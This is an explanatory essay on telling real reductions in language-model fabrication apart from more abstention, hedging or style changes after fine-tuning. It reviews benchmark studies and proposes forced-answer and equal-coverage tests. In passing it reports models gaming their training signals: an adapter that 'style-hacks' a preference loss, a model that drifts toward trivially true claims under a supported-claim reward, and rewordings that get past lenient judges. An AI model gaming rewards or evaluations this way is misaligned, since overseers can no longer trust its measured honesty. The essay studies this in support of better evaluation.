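Suppose a model wrongly says that Edmund Harle died in York, and its measured fabrication rate falls after fine-tuning. If it now correctly answers "Whitby", although fine-tuning didn't teach it that fact, its recall has improved. If it says that it doesn't know, it is answering selectively. But it may also reply, "Edmund Harle is widely believed to have died in York," and a lenient judge may not count this as a fabrication, even though the model has only reworded the same false claim.

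A single rate is not enough to distinguish these outcomes. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models on entities from a database of linked facts. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.80% of the entities correctly, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%. Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma less than 3%, which accounts for the whole difference.

Tracking what replaces each false answer is more informative. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) did this for models that reasoned for longer, with no further training. Grok-3 mini declined to answer in 93.1% of the cases where it stopped giving a false answer on SimpleQA. The same method works for fine-tuning. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts questions by whether the original model answered them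 correctly, then checks which ones the tuned model declines.

### Whether selective answering is a real improvement

There is a good case that declining to answer is a real reduction in fabrication. A reader who sees "I don't know" can look elsewhere instead of possibly repeating a wrong answer. Declining the right questions also requires some information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Trained with the binary retrieval-augmented reward of Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B declined 27.5% of the GPQA science questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. Declining at random would have left that accuracy unchanged.

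*Do I Really Know?* (2026) trained models to check their own answers for consistency. Compared with the base models, the trained models declined fewer questions they could have answered, and their precision was similar or better. A comparison method called knowledge probing also reduced fabrication, but it discarded many correct answers, especially in smaller models.

The opposing argument is that fine-tuning only makes the model more cautious, since it still can't correctly answer where Harle died. If so, a developer could get the same result by discarding the original model's least confident answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the size of the abstention reward as a direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and fewer false answers, which would be expected if training mainly moved the confidence threshold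 for answering.

Models can also learn to abstain without learning when they should. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) reports that 56.7% of the abstentions by a fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B were appropriate, and calls this near-random. It is near-random only if about half of the questions called for an abstention. The original model answered 16.7% of 7,839 questions correctly, so random abstentions on those questions would have been appropriate about 83% of the time.

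Selective answering is a real improvement when the tuned model makes fewer errors than the original would make with the same number of answers. Otherwise, the developer has only changed how cautious the model is. That may still be sensible, but it isn't evidence that the model uses its knowledge better.

*KARL* (2026) reports that its reinforcement learning method reduced the hallucination rate on Natural Questions by 38.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 20.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, while accuracy rose by 4.0% and 3.3%. Abstaining more often can't explain the higher accuracy. But the models had trained on 19,200 questions from the same dataset, so they may have learned what kind of answer is expected.

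### The claim that alignment is superficial

The worry that fine-tuning changes style more than substance goes back to 2023, when several groups trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models had nearly caught up with it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested that claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

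On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, however, the score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 17 to 10 after training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations, and that of the 13-billion-parameter version fell from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitation model compared two learning algorithms in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got the content wrong.

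Some of the drop may be due to format, because the test required an exact match and conversational answers are wordy. Training on 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions raised the two scores to 22 and 27. That gain is equally hard to interpret, because the answers came from ChatGPT and may have taught the models new facts. The crowdworkers' ratings matter more, because they show that people without specialist knowledge preferred confident answers and missed the errors. A higher preference score is therefore poor evidence that a model fabricates less.

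In the same month, *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning mainly selects a format. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, and *LIMA* used 1,000. Read strictly, the hypothesis implies that fine-tuning could improve the wording of answers but add little to their accuracy. Lambert thinks it understates the effect of fine-tuning.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that performance on several tasks kept improving as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuned models could also absorb new knowledge and use it to answer multi-step questions. The paper calls the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. Its results count against the idea that 1,000 examples are enough, but they don't show how much of an improvement in truthfulness is superficial.

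Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured this by training only the last matrix of a pretrained Llama 2, which turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token. If $f_b(x)$ is the final activation for text $x$, $W_b$ the original matrix and $\Delta W$ the trained change, the new scores are

$$(W_b + \Delta W)\,f_b(x).$$

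The researchers trained $\Delta W$ to reproduce the predictions of the chat version of Llama 2. They kept everything before the last matrix fixed, including the layers that retrieve facts. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems and the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative.

| Test | Pretrained | Last matrix trained | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
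| TruthfulQA, 13B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 0.037 | 0.140 | 0.230 |
| Mathematics, 13B | 0.066 | 0.226 | 0.324 |

The last matrix alone recovered 94% of the chat model's gain on TruthfulQA for the smaller model and 67% for the larger one. But a superficial change in this sense can still make an answer true. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, and a model that becomes more likely to begin with "No" may deny a myth it would otherwise have repeated. The same change would do little to help it answer a question about where Harle died.

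Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define superficiality by the amount of information that adaptation needs. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

$P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model. It may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or LoRA weights, all of which count toward its length. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Without such a program, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

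The study covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, not factual recall, but a rough calculation shows why its measure could be useful for studying fabrication. Identifying one person among a million takes about 20 bits, and one town among a thousand takes about 10, so a program of 4,358 bits could store only about 145 facts like Harle's place of death. If a change that small reduced fabrication on thousands of unrelated questions, it could hardly have done so by adding facts. It would have had to change how the model used what it already stored, or how readily it answered.

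### An adapter that can only change feature strengths

These experiments don't identify the concepts that fine-tuning strengthens or weakens. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method that does, called Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL). FSRL keeps a chat model and its SAE fixed and trains a small network, called an adapter, to adjust the strengths of the SAE's features at one layer.

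Let $h$ be the residual stream at that layer and $f$ the feature strengths that the SAE finds in it. The adapter computes

$$z = W_a h + b_a, \qquad v = \text{sign}(z)\,\text{ReLU}(|z| - \tau),$$

where training sets the matrix $W_a$, the constants $b_a$ and the positive thresholds $\tau$. Each feature has its own entry in $z$, $v$ and $\tau$. With a threshold of 0.2, a value of 0.5 in $z$ strengthens the feature by 0.3, a value of −0.5 weakens it by 0.3, and a value of 0.1 has no effect. The new strengths and the new residual stream are

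$$f' = \text{ReLU}(f + v), \qquad h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(f' - f).$$

ReLU keeps the strengths from becoming negative. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct passes through unchanged, so the adapter can add or subtract only existing feature directions. The method therefore adds no new features at this layer, which is one requirement for reweighting. But changing only the strengths of existing features doesn't rule out new facts.

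FSRL is also related to LoRA. As long as the same features stay above their thresholds, the correction is a linear function of $h$ plus a constant. If $A$ is the matrix of that function, $c$ the constant and $W$ a matrix in the next layer, then

$$W h' = (W + WA)\,h + Wc.$$

The adapter thus acts like adding $WA$ to the weights, where the rank of $WA$ is at most the number of steered features. That number averaged 95 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 58 in the 9-billion-parameter version. Unlike a LoRA update, $WA$ depends on the text. The derivation leaves out the rule that strengths can't be negative, so it is approximate for the final version of the method.

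The researchers trained the adapter on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs, using simple preference optimization (SimPO). For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, SimPO minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 5$. An extra penalty keeps the number of steered features low. If a model finds both answers equally likely per token, the loss is $\log(1 + e^5)$, or about 5.01, which is a useful reference point for the results.

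### What the adapter learned

To interpret the adapter, Ferrao and colleagues had another language model sort the features by their text descriptions. "Style" features concern things like punctuation, lists and code formatting, and "alignment" features cover honesty but also ethics, safety and refusals. The researchers then zeroed the adapter's changes to each group and measured the loss again.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
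|---|---|---|
| Style features, share of active features | 19% → 50% | 12% → 42% |
| Alignment features, share of active features | 23% → 13% | 19% → 9% |
| Loss of the original model | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Loss with the adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss without its changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Loss without its changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

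In the smaller model, most of the improvement depended on style. Without the changes to style features, the loss was close to that of a model with no preference between the answers. Removing the changes to alignment features made almost no difference. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", because the adapter meets the training objective by changing how answers are presented.

The evidence from the larger model is weaker. Removing the style changes undid only about a fifth of its improvement, and removing both groups still left more than half.

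The drop in active alignment features is also smaller than it looks, because the figures are shares and adding style features lowers the share of every other kind. If the two groups don't overlap, this alone would lower the alignment share by about 37% in the smaller model, where the measured drop was 44%. In a sample, a human annotator agreed with only a little over half of the "alignment" labels. Even if every mislabelled feature had no effect, the average style feature in the smaller model would still have more than 21 times the effect of the average alignment feature.

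The next table gives benchmark scores in percent. Full SimPO trains all the weights instead of an adapter. The last version of each model uses a new adapter trained without access to the style features.

| Model | MMLU | TruthfulQA | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, original | 30.11 | 55.77 | 53.45 |
| 2B, full SimPO | 50.28 | 61.35 | 4.40 |
| 2B, adapter | 41.95 | 56.10 | 7.05 |
| 2B, adapter without style features | 42.34 | 60.13 | 1.97 |
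| 9B, original | 33.86 | 61.02 | 75.73 |
| 9B, full SimPO | 58.24 | 59.4 | 77.78 |
| 9B, adapter | 43.69 | 62.08 | 0.00 |
| 9B, adapter without style features | 40.49 | 62.80 | 18.57 |

The standard adapter barely changed TruthfulQA scores. The smaller model's gain of 0.33 points is well within the reported uncertainty of 1.67. Mathematical reasoning collapsed in both models, but changing feature strengths doesn't always cause this. An earlier adapter for the smaller model, which used a different SAE and allowed negative strengths, reached nearly the same loss, 2.60, and still solved 44.05% of the mathematics problems.

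The MMLU results need more caution. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the original models did little better. The test format probably suited them badly, since a model that could solve three-quarters of the mathematics problems is unlikely to have known so little. The gains after training therefore probably come largely from better handling of that format.

The adapter also damaged ordinary writing. On AlpacaEval, the 9-billion-parameter model's win rate fell from 34.71% to 0.20% with the standard adapter, and to 5.57% with an adapter trained without style features. Sample outputs from the standard adapter ran words together, and a list of Broadway performers included people who don't seem to exist, such as Natalia Baryshnikov.

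The smaller model's adapter without style features wrote more readable text, but it falsely called Barbra Streisand a seven-time Tony winner, even though it scored more than four points higher on TruthfulQA than the original model. The original model also made mistakes on the same prompt, such as listing the composer Stephen Sondheim as an actor. These few samples are not enough to determine which version fabricates more, but they show that a model can score higher on TruthfulQA and still fabricate facts.

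### Why TruthfulQA cannot settle the question

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model is likely to give because people often write them. A typical subject for such a test is a myth about cracking one's knuckles, not Harle's place of death. A model could therefore stop repeating many misconceptions and still invent facts about obscure people.

Ferrao and colleagues also used a multiple-choice version, MC2, in which the model doesn't write an answer at all. For each question, the score is

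$$\frac{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} P(a)}{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} P(a) + \sum_{a \in \text{false}} P(a)},$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability that the model assigns to a ready-made answer $a$. It measures preferences among given sentences. The model has no opportunity to abstain or to add an invented detail, so the score can't serve as a fabrication rate.

The wording of the answer options can also give away the right one. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) describes simple rules that could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar form and length where possible.

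That reduced the problem but didn't remove it. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a simple classifier that sees only six surface features, including negation, hedging and length, can still pick out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Fine-tuning could therefore raise a model's score merely by making it favor cautious denials.

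The researchers also had a language model generate 131 pairs in which the false answer has the features typical of true ones, and checked them by hand. A classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on TruthfulQA got only 26.7% of these pairs right, far below chance, so it had learned to rely on wording. Training it instead on a cleaned set of 476 pairs raised this to 45.0%. The same six features separate true from false answers even better in HaluEval QA, another popular hallucination benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.973. A study of fabrication needs free-form answers to factual questions, followed by tests that separate the possible causes of any improvement.

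### Forcing answers and equalizing coverage

The simplest test is to have the model answer every question, before and after fine-tuning, with no penalty for guessing. Selective answering then can't affect the score, and better recall shows up as more right answers. When Chen and colleagues did this on GPQA, Qwen3-8B got 48.2% right before training with the binary reward and 48.8% after, while Qwen3-4B fell slightly, from 44.2% to 42.6%. When the models could abstain, they gave far fewer wrong answers after training, so nearly all of that reduction came from selective answering.

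Forced accuracy can also rise because the tuned model handles the answer format better. As in the Alpaca experiment, both versions therefore need the same example answers, and the questions should include facts the original model could state only sometimes. The judge should accept any wording that gives the right fact.

Forcing a model to answer doesn't show whether it has become better at choosing which questions to decline. To test that, researchers can rank each model's answers by confidence, such as by how often repeated samples agree, and compare equal numbers of the most confident answers.

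Suppose a model answers all 100 questions in a test and gets 48 wrong. After fine-tuning, it answers only 60 and gets 24 wrong, half as many as before. If 24 of the original model's 60 most confident answers were also wrong, fine-tuning has only raised the confidence threshold for answering. The developer could have had the same result by discarding the original model's 40 least confident answers.

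If the tuned model instead gets 12 of its 60 answers wrong, something has improved. Either it has become better at discriminating between what it knows and what it doesn't, or it recalls more facts. Forcing it to answer the 40 questions that it declined separates these possibilities:

| | Wrong among 60 | Right among 60 | Right among the other 40, when forced | Right among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
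| Original model | 24 | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| Only the threshold moved | 24 | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| Better discrimination | 12 | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| Recall gain | 12 | 48 | 20 | 68 |

If the model only gets better at discrimination, the total number of right answers stays at 52, but more of them are among the 60 answers it chooses to give. If the gain is in recall, the total rises to 68. A real model may improve in both ways, and the total then rises by less. The test also needs more questions than this example has. With 60 answers from each model, the difference between error rates of 40% and 20% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points if the two sets of answers are independent.

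Few studies report this comparison. After training, Qwen3-8B chose which GPQA questions to decline better than chance, but the results do not show whether its 60.9% accuracy on the rest is higher than the original model would achieve by answering the same number of questions, chosen by confidence. Part of the apparent gain in discrimination could therefore have been available without training.

### Controlling for detail, hedges and features

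Long answers need a similar comparison at an equal number of claims. Researchers can ask both versions for the same number of facts about Harle, or rank the claims in each answer by confidence and keep the same number from each. The claims should also be equally specific. "Harle died in England" and "Harle died in Whitby" each count as one claim, but the first is much easier to get right. When the binary-reward study instead rewarded Qwen3 for the share of supported claims, the model drifted toward trivially true general statements and correct but irrelevant facts.

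Hedges are harder to handle because they can be empty or useful. To check their effect, evaluators can remove them before the text goes to the judge, so that "Harle probably died in York" becomes "Harle died in York". Suppose an answer makes ten claims, four of them false, and fine-tuning adds "probably" to three of the false claims and three of the true ones. If the judge skips hedged claims, it will count one false claim in four, and the rate will seem to fall from 40% to 25%, but with the hedges removed it will still be 40%.

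The hedges in this example do carry some information, since half of the hedged claims are false but only a quarter of the others are. A study should report that separately as a gain in how well the model signals doubt, not as a reduction in false claims. If the model had hedged every claim, the hedges would not have helped the reader decide which ones to check.

It also helps to look at where fine-tuning changes the model's predictions. Prasad and colleagues, whose 58% reduction came partly from a monitoring system, found that training moved the model's predictions further from the original model's on unsupported claims than on supported ones. If training had only changed the model's general style, there would be no obvious reason for the shift to be larger on unsupported claims.

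The most direct test reverses the changes in selected features and checks whether the fabrications return. For a set $S$ of existing features, researchers can replace the tuned model's activation $h'$ with

$$h' - \sum_{k \in S}(f'_k - f_k)\,v_k,$$

where $f_k$ and $f'_k$ are the strengths of feature $k$ before and after fine-tuning on the same text, and $v_k$ is its direction. They should also reverse equally large changes in other features, to check that any effect is not just general disruption.

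If the improvement disappears when $S$ contains style features, it depended on presentation. If it disappears when $S$ contains the signals for known and unknown names, it depended on the model's estimate of its own knowledge, and the forced-answer test can show whether recall changed too. FSRL makes the removal test easy because the adapter records every change it makes. So far, Ferrao and colleagues have measured only how these removals affect preference loss. A far more direct test of whether reweighting can reduce fabrication would be to train the same adapter with a reward for factual accuracy and count false claims at equal coverage after each removal.
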